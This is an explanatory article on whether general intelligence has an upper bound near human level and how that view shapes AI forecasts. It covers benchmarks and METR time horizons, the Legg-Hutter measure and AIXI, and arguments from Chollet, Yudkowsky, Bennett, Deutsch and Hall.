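# Whether general intelligence has an upper bound near human level, and how forecasters revise their expectations of AI

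## What a ceiling near human level would mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and achieve goals across a wide range of tasks. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and for most of the history of computing, machines beat them only at narrow tasks such as arithmetic or chess. In the 2020s, a single large AI model can write software, prove theorems and translate. As these models match people on more tasks, an old disagreement has come to matter in practice. Some people think general intelligence has an upper limit not far above the best human minds, while others think human level is an arbitrary point on a long scale.

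The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person and could then design still better machines. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, doubted that this process would lead to runaway improvement. But he described human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that starts with the cockroach, and expected machines to pass that point within 30 or 40 years. Anyone who forecasts AI has to assume something, knowingly or not, about what happens once machines reach human level.

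### Three claims about a ceiling

People who say that AI will hit a ceiling may mean that intelligence has some upper bound, which almost nobody disputes. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists limits that would apply to any mind: the speed of light, the energy that computation needs, problems that no algorithm can solve, and experiments on weather or living things that can run only as fast as the processes they study. None of these limits establishes where the upper bound lies relative to human intelligence.

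The claim that the bound lies near human level is much stronger. Walsh saw no reason to suppose that humans are close to the limit, but also little reason why the limit must be far beyond them. Ten years later, Genewein and colleagues call a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". A ceiling on individual AI systems would leave open how capable an organised group of them could become. Even if no single system could ever be cleverer than a good scientist, a company could still run a hundred thousand copies of one day and night, and the copies could share what they learned.

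A separate claim, about engineering, is that today's methods will stall around human level, wherever the bound on intelligence lies. This claim has serious support. In a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, reported in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up language models would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general ability of a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes the best-known version of the argument, which comes from the AI scientist Yann LeCun. He holds that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and has proposed a different design to supply both. His proposal assumes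 that the obstacle is the design of current systems rather than a limit on intelligence itself. The review also describes a more pessimistic variant, in which current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architecture that would, so progress depends on a human breakthrough.

Predictions that AI will plateau have a poor record so far. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, critics said in 2022 that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns, and AI systems have since passed each predicted plateau, though a plateau could still come.

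The belief that intelligence has a ceiling is often confused with the belief that its usefulness does. *The Three AI Pills* (thezvi, 2026) describes people who expect much more advanced AI but think that the practical value of extra intelligence will reach a limit. Their view can be true even if intelligence itself has a great deal of room to grow.

### Which humans

"Human level" covers a wide range, so whether a machine has reached it depends on who takes the test. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The group's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how about forty strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, worked on 23 of the problems for four and a half hours with internet access. Teams solved between 13% and 26%, averaging 19%. If a problem counts as solved when any team solved it, the human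 score rises to about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model in 2025, scored 22%.

The model solved five problems, more than the average team but fewer than the best team (six) or all the teams combined (eight). The median person would presumably have solved none. Epoch AI also weighted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, which raised the two human figures to roughly 30% and 52%. But the same weighting gave the model nearly twice its real score on the full benchmark, so the adjusted numbers deserve little trust.

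By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The same model scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to ordinary office procedures. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also shows it leading in mathematics but not in software engineering. A system like this is better than the best experts at one kind of task and quite possibly worse than a competent clerk at another, so the claim that "AI has reached human level" is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the people being compared.

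Companies use the term "AGI" in different ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of this once technical term has shifted.

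Genewein and colleagues offer clearer definitions, in which AGI is a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Because abilities are uneven, they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things already. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. For example, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do it perhaps ten times faster. They specify 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, so the human standard would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, people could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

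The definitions of AGI and superintelligence are far apart. A machine that matched the best expert in every field, and went no further, would be well past AGI and well short of superintelligence. A ceiling near human level would fall between the two, so AGI would be possible but superintelligence would not.

### Where progress could stop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what might happen if AI systems did more and more of the work of building their successors. Ord's starting point is simple growth. If A stands for capability and improves in proportion to its own size, then dA/dt = kA, and A rises exponentially for ever. A ceiling enters as a damping term:

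dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the height of the ceiling. When A is a hundredth of K, the damping removes only 1% of the growth, and the curve looks like a pure exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then the curve flattens into an S. The early part of the curve therefore contains almost no information about where the top is, and Ord stresses that the top could lie many orders of magnitude above the start. If the limit is instead on speed, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time, progress may settle into a steady exponential and continue.

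Ord then names six points at which AI capabilities could stop improving. The last column of the table below adds what would have to be true for each point to be near human level.

| Where progress stops | What holds it there | What would put the stop near human level |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game, and cannot predict some chaotic systems or other agents | People already reason almost as well as anything can, or the world is too unpredictable for better reasoning to help |
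| Intelligence per unit of resource | Matter and energy are finite: the solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy | Brains already get nearly all the thought that physics allows, and larger machines gain little |
| The hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits | Silicon runs out at about the computing power of a brain |
| The algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Neural networks cannot acquire some abilities that people have |
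| Training data | Existing data lack much information, above all what people never put into words | A system that learns from human work cannot surpass the people who did the work |
| An earlier stall | Flaws in the first AI system stop the climb before anything else does | That system happens to start out near human level |

Only the top two rows describe limits on intelligence itself. The others describe limits on today's methods, which a new kind of chip, learning algorithm or source of data would lift. If those methods stall, the stall will last only until someone finds a replacement. The data limit is the one most obviously tied to human level, because people wrote most of what these models first learn from. The first row relates most obviously to the nature of intelligence, but it implies a ceiling near human level only if humans are close to perfect or if being more intelligent than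 humans brings little practical advantage.

### How people measure and forecast progress

A benchmark, such as FrontierMath, is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored and compared. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and models often reach that ceiling fast. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. When scores level off at the top of a benchmark, the test has run out of hard questions. Scores also depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

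The time horizon is an attempt at a scale without a fixed top. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), of the independent evaluator METR, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals do the tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve for the probability of success, p, against human time, t:

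p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log t)))

The 50% horizon is the time t at which p equals one half, which occurs when log t = a/b. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter. A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system works, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. Tasks at the 50% horizon don't all have even odds of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

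In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) estimated that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, and that one leading model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes.

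A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events.

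Four groups produce most of these forecasts. AI researchers answer large surveys. They know the technology, but none has a track record on AGI, and their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, have shown their skill mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve soon, and that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events. Specialist modellers build explicit projections, for instance by estimating the brain's computing power and when training runs will match it. Anyone can inspect their assumptions, but a modest change in one of them can move the answer by decades. Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they have a financial stake in what the public believes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

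Views about the ceiling affect all of these forecasts. Someone who puts the bound just above the best experts can accept every result up to that level and still give superintelligence a probability near zero. Someone who expects current methods to stall will also expect AGI later, and will see each new gain as one of the last. Forecasters can draw very different conclusions from the same data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons, places the inflection point on 6 June 2025, and concludes that a plateau may come soon. METR fits an exponential to the same data and rejects the S-curve, because it sees no slowdown and because small changes in the early data greatly change the projected maximum.

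Later measurements favour METR's reading, because the gains grew, whereas they should shrink past a turning point. The longest measured horizon rose from two and a quarter hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about five for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and to about twelve for Opus 4.6 about two and a half months later. Cotra, a specialist forecaster who now works at METR, had made a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March thought it much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). However, the Opus 4.6 measurement is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and a committed believer in the plateau could point to the low end.

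Both kinds of forecaster can also find support in METR's update of November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still rising exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who expects a ceiling will take the models' weak judgment as evidence of one, while a forecaster who doesn't will think judgment is hard to train because nobody can check the answers automatically, and will wait for the next model.

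## Formal upper bounds on intelligence

The claim that humans are near the top of the scale of intelligence requires a scale with a maximum. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known one in *Universal Intelligence*. They turned an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula, and their theory describes exactly which agent reaches the maximum. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, still base their definitions of AGI and superintelligence on this measure.

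### The Legg-Hutter measure

In this theory an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head will be right half the time on average, and no strategy does better. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

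An agent's performance in one environment is the total reward it can expect there:

V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here π is the agent, μ is the environment, and r₁, r₂, … are the rewards in successive turns. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite. They also require that a computer could in principle simulate each environment, because otherwise nobody could test an agent in it. Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, from coin games to simulated worlds.

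An infinite collection rules out a plain average, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure the complexity of an environment, K(μ), as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. By this standard a string of a trillion zeros is simple, because a very short program can print it, while a long string of random digits almost never has a short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Adding everything up gives the measure:

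Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum Σ runs over all the permitted environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it can only play chess, which carries little weight as a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that only keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards would score higher, because it would pick up simple patterns in almost every environment.

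The weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

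### AIXI, the agent at the top

No agent can score above 1, because no environment gives more than 1 in total reward and the weights add up to no more than 1. The true maximum is slightly lower. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one of the permitted environments is a "hell" that gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent loses a little there. This limit is only a consequence of how Legg and Hutter built the scale, and we can learn little about minds from it.

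Hutter described the best possible agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible account of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the accounts that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then considers every action it could take and every future that might follow, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No other agent can score higher, because AIXI's starting probabilities are the same as the weights in the measure.

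Even AIXI makes mistakes, because it has to learn. When it predicts a sequence that follows a fixed rule, the theory guarantees only that its number of errors will not exceed some multiple of the length of the shortest program for that rule, so it can make many errors when the rule is complicated. A less intelligent player can also do better than AIXI. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The most intelligent action is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, and that knowledge may not be enough. Genewein and colleagues say that superintelligence in general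 would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces some output would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and there is no general method for telling which. Even if that problem were solved, the calculation over all possible futures would be far too large to carry out. The universal intelligence measure has the same difficulty, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) uses an approximation to build a practical test. Programs can also approximate AIXI, and more computing power brings them closer. But Genewein and colleagues note that, for the brute-force versions, the computation needed for each equal step up in intelligence grows rapidly.

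In 2007 Legg and Hutter thought it conceivable that computable agents had a lower maximum score than AIXI. Leike and Hutter later proved that no such gap exists for a slightly different version of the measure. A computable agent can store a table of AIXI's actions for a fixed number of turns and do anything afterwards. If later rewards count for little, a long enough table brings the agent's score as close to the maximum as desired. The proof shows that such agents exist, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one. With ten possible observations per turn, a table covering twenty turns would need about 10²⁰ entries, and no algorithm can fill them all in.

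### Tic-tac-toe and chess

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses two games to show what an upper bound on intelligence would mean. One is tic-tac-toe. In a world that consisted only of this game, intelligence would be the ability to win, or at least not to lose. Perfect strategies exist, and a program can learn one just by playing against itself. After that, no further gain in intelligence is possible, and a faster computer would only play the same moves sooner.

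Chess also has a perfect strategy. The player works through every possible continuation to the end of the game, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. But the number of continuations is astronomically large. Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. In practice nobody can reach the upper bound in chess, so players can keep improving indefinitely, with less and less room left to improve.

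Hutter thinks the real world is more like chess than tic-tac-toe, and much richer than either. He thinks it may be so rich that intelligence has no upper limit. If a limit exists, minds that have reached it can differ only in their speed and the information they have.

### How near is near?

Suppose a chess program's skill is I, on a scale where perfect play is 1, and successive versions score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The gains shrink, and the program seems to have nearly finished improving. Hutter points out that the scale 1/(1 − I) would work just as well, since it keeps all the players in the same order. On that scale, the three versions score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play is infinitely far away.

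Which scale is better depends on what the score is for. If I is the chance of getting one step of a job right, and a job has 100 independent steps, the three versions compare like this:

| Chance of getting a step right, I | 1/(1 − I) | Chance of getting all 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% |

Suppose a job has 100 independent steps and fails if any step fails. A system that completes each step with probability 0.9 almost never finishes the job, while one at 0.999 finishes it about 90% of the time. Improving from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the success rate to 99%, which leaves little room for further gains on this job. On a job of 10,000 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from almost zero to about 37%.

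Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because an extra 0.001 seems like only slightly more intelligence. But he adds that among agents very close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race.

Chess players use yet another scale. An Elo rating depends on results against other players, and the difference d between two ratings translates into odds:

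odds that the stronger player wins = 10^(d/400)

A gap of 400 Elo points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 800 means 100 to 1. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, and people often describe their progress as linear, but it is exponential in terms of the underlying strength. Ord sees no agreement on which scale is the natural one for AI, and is not sure that the question has an answer.

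Elo can also make a gap look tiny. Suppose a perfect tic-tac-toe player faces one who loses once in a thousand games and draws the rest. Elo counts a draw as half a win, so it puts them about a third of a point apart. But if we measure the average number of games between losses, the imperfect player scores 1,000 and the perfect player scores infinity.

Ord uses a similar example to warn against reading too much into curves that shoot upwards. If an AI system's average time between failures rises faster and faster and becomes infinite on a certain date, the graph has a singularity there, but the system has only reached 100% reliability at a certain kind of task. Physicists call a singularity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. After decades of work, they found that the edge of a black hole, where their equations seemed to break down, is one. An essential singularity,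 like the one at the black hole's centre, remains whatever measure they choose. Switching from a quantity to a percentage can remove a singularity, but switching to its logarithm never does, because the logarithm grows without limit whenever the quantity does.

METR's time horizon is a little like an average time between failures. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system is perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, however long they are. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Conversely, a model whose benchmark score rises from 98% to 99% has halved its error rate, even though it seems to have hit a ceiling.

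These scales all put players in the same order, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds have a single order. If AI is a strange kind of intelligence, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at obvious tasks, so neither such a failure nor brilliance at one kind of task will be enough to show whether a system has outstanding general intelligence. The Legg-Hutter measure produces a single order only by assigning each environment a fixed weight.

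### The choice of weights

The weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the language they are written in. For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length. Changing the language therefore adds at most a constant to any measure of complexity, and at most a constant number of errors for an agent that only makes predictions.

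Leike and Hutter proved that agents that act have no such protection. They constructed a language in which one of the simplest possible worlds is a trap. The agent receives its usual rewards as long as it follows some arbitrary rule, but gets zero reward forever if it breaks the rule once. An AIXI that starts with this language considers the trap very likely and obeys the rule, so it never finds out that the trap isn't there. If the rule is to predict only every third digit correctly, AIXI does worse than someone guessing by tossing a coin.

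On any version of the measure, some version of AIXI therefore scores almost as low as possible. With a suitable choice of language, an agent that does nothing can also score very near the maximum. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a single environment has a weight of 0.999, and the agent's first action there leads either to full reward for ever or to none. Every agent therefore scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending almost entirely on its first move. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) also notes that AIXI may never settle into optimal behaviour if its starting weights are badly chosen.

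Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A 2010 attempt to define a fair average over all languages, based on how easily each can imitate the others, showed that no such average exists. So a statement like "humans reach 90% of the maximum" would mean nothing until someone specified the language, and a critic could always choose a different one.

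### The no-free-lunch argument

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, so any method that does better on some must do worse on others. Chollet concluded that every intelligence is specialised, including human intelligence. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. If he is right, a machine could not be far above humans in general intelligence, because general intelligence does not exist.

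Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts the theorem but denies that it applies to the actual world. If every possible sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss would be as likely to be tails as heads. Learning from experience would be useless, and no predictor could beat chance. In the actual world, something that has come up heads a thousand times will most likely do so again.

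Once the world has patterns, some methods are more general than others. Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula from probability theory, estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails it gives tails a chance of one in six. Within a few hundred tosses it does nearly as well on the 73% coin as the rule designed for it, and it adapts to any other bias.
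- A person can also notice that the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule never would, and would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads each time.
- Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction inside AIXI, would eventually find any pattern that a short program can generate. Like AIXI, it is impossible to run.

If the tosses are completely random, the more general methods lose very little by looking for a pattern. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Chollet's octopus, arguing that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not because human brains solve a much broader range of problems. Legg and Hutter gave a similar answer to the no-free-lunch objection in 2007, noting that the theorem assumes all environments count equally, which is not true in their measure.

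This reply seems decisive against the argument from the theorem. The argument would also imply that humans are no more intelligent than octopuses or random guessers, because humans do no better than either when averaged over all possible problems. People obviously do better than random guessers in practice, so such an average cannot be the right test of intelligence. But Yudkowsky's list doesn't show how much room there is above humans. No computer can run the only method he places above them, and a practical machine would have to fall below that method.

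Chollet also argued, without relying on the theorem, that no brain can become arbitrarily intelligent alone. Children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence, he wrote, so intelligence must lie partly in the surrounding culture. Yudkowsky replied that brains evolved to rely on whatever is always present. The visual part of the brain, for example, needs light in childhood to develop properly because children have always had light. The fact that people need a culture doesn't show that every possible mind would need one, or that the culture has to be human.

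### Does the body set the limit?

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the trouble with the choice of language is a sign of a deeper mistake. Software does nothing until some hardware runs it, and the hardware determines what the software does. He writes the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the body and surroundings in which it pursues its goals. A claim that f₁ is the most intelligent program possible is subjective because it leaves out f₂. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances.

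Proponents of AIXI accept part of this. AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI is not computable, none of them can contain AIXI or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and credit Meulemans and colleagues with an extension in which the agent is part of its environment and can reason about other agents like itself.

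In his own theory, Bennett treats the agent as part of the environment. A body, or a particular computer, gives the agent a limited "vocabulary" of distinctions it can make. Within that vocabulary, the best learner chooses the rule that fits its examples while ruling out as little else as possible. Bennett calls this the weakest correct rule, and uses weakness where AIXI uses simplicity. An agent reaches the upper bound on intelligence when it has the best vocabulary for the task and chooses the weakest correct rule within it. No real system can reach this bound, because it may require an unlimited vocabulary and anything people can build is finite. Bennett concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited, than has been theorised".

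His objection weakens any claim that a program is optimal regardless of what runs it. But his own bound assumes that all tasks within a vocabulary are equally likely, which others would dispute. He argues that any other weighting would mean the environment favours some goals over others. Legg, Hutter and Yudkowsky all reject equal weights, though they are weighting environments rather than tasks. His conclusion also doesn't support a ceiling near human level. Human brains are finite and have bodies too, so his limits apply to people as much as to machines, and engineers can give a machine more sensors or a larger memory.

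### Where humans are on the scale

The theory shows that an agent with given information and starting assumptions has a best possible course of action, which extra intelligence cannot improve on. It also shows that even this ideal agent would be ignorant of many things and would sometimes fail. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that such general limits seldom settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

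The theory does not specify how far humans are below the maximum. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but could not tell how they would do in complex ones. Much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, and most computable environments look nothing like the ones it evolved for. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore people. Humans would presumably score higher if the measure were limited to tasks that people care about. But as Genewein and colleagues note, a strict limit of this sort would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

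Hutter returned to the question in 2012. He considered the possibility that people are already close to the best that any mind can do, and wrote, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He observed that behaviour that seems irrational often turns out to be sensible once one understands the person's real goal, so people may achieve their goals better than they appear to. But he saw no good argument that humans are near the limit of what biology allows, let alone of what machines could reach. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and humans than dogs, in ways that go beyond speed, and he found it plausible that the series continues.

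Hutter also wrote that if people were close to the limit, faster minds could differ from them only in speed and information. A person could then record a society of such minds, play the recording back in slow motion, and understand what was going on.

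## Arguments that humans are already close to the top

Hutter saw no good argument that humans are near the limit of intelligence, but others think they have one. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds can already think anything that any mind could think, so machines may become faster than people but never different in kind. François Chollet argues that intelligence is a kind of efficiency, which has a maximum, and that clever people are close to it.

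### Universality

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) writes that some experts consider human level special because of the Church-Turing thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. In the 1930s Turing described an imaginary machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program that any other can run. According to the thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what such a machine can. Yampolskiy adds that people still debate whether anyone can prove the thesis.

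Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing and wrote *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues against the fear that humans might be to AGIs as insects are to humans. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

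In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he considers the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Perhaps the aliens have a special brain part for it. Deutsch replies that a brain part works by sending electrical signals and changing chemical levels, so an artificial device could calculate which signals to send, and a person fitted with it would gain the missing ability.

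In the software half of his argument, Deutsch says that thinking means creating explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses, an account he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this account, a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest runs a very sophisticated program supplied by its genes, but it explains nothing. People telling a story about the wolf are doing a different kind of thing. Deutsch thinks there is no higher kind of thinking than explanation, because a part of the world that people could never understand would be no different from magic.

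Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults can't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, barring brain damage. In his view, they lack knowledge, a culture that supports it, or the wish to acquire it. He even guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons.

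That guess weakens Deutsch's case. If an ape's brain could run a human mind, universal hardware doesn't explain why people are more intelligent than apes. The difference must be in the software, and a machine's software might be as far above ours as ours is above an ape's. Deutsch can rule this out only by insisting that no higher level of the ability to explain exists, and he offers no test of that.

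People might be able to understand every answer that a machine finds and still be far worse than the machine at finding answers. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years. Deutsch could fairly say that the answer was within human reach, but human mathematicians had not found it. The economics writer Noah Smith recounts on his blog Noahpinion that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution.

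### A calculation by hand

Consider what it would take for a person to do the work of a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. To produce one word or part of a word, such a model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Someone who did one operation every five seconds, without sleeping, would need:

2 × 10¹¹ operations × 5 seconds = 10¹² seconds ≈ 32,000 years

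At a thousand numbers per page, the parameters alone would fill 100 million pages. If the person made one mistake in every million operations, the calculation would contain about 200,000 errors. These limits don't contradict the Church-Turing thesis, which assumes unlimited time and paper and no mistakes. But the intelligence of real minds depends heavily on speed, memory and reliability.

Cheap computers are universal in the same sense. Yampolskiy mentions the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if sped up. With enough storage, a 286 could eventually run any program that a modern data centre runs, but it is still far from the top of the range of computers.

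A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who knew no Chinese could spend 32,000 years calculating the first word of a model's reply in Chinese and still not know what it meant. So the hardware part of Deutsch's argument can't support the claim about explanations, which needs its own argument.

Deutsch concedes that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people could use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. If Deutsch is right, people could keep up with machines as both improve, and could become far more capable than anyone alive today. His argument therefore does not support a ceiling near the present human level.

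### Hall's universal learner

The computer scientist John Storrs Hall used "universality" in a more demanding sense. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learner can improve itself without limit, and whether humans have reached it. Building a machine as intelligent as a person would not settle either question, because the machine might only be able to build another like itself.

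Hall gives several reasons to doubt that such a level exists. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimp-level AI, and people may also have limits that they can't see. Self-improving programs such as Eurisko, from the early 1980s, worked for a while and then stopped improving. Any fast learner must favour some kinds of ideas over others, and the more strongly it favours them, the more it will miss.

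Hall compares modern humans with Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger but whose technology, he says, hardly changed for 100,000 years. He thinks such a large contrast requires a difference in kind, such as a general ability to learn. Even if he is right, this shows only that our ancestors crossed one threshold, and there could be others above it.

Hall finds the example of science most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, grow old and become set in their ways. The scientific community outlives them, and when one person's preferences lead nowhere, somebody else's may fit the problem. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. He concludes that a universal level exists and that science has reached it, though the average individual may be just below. He suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one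 with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially.

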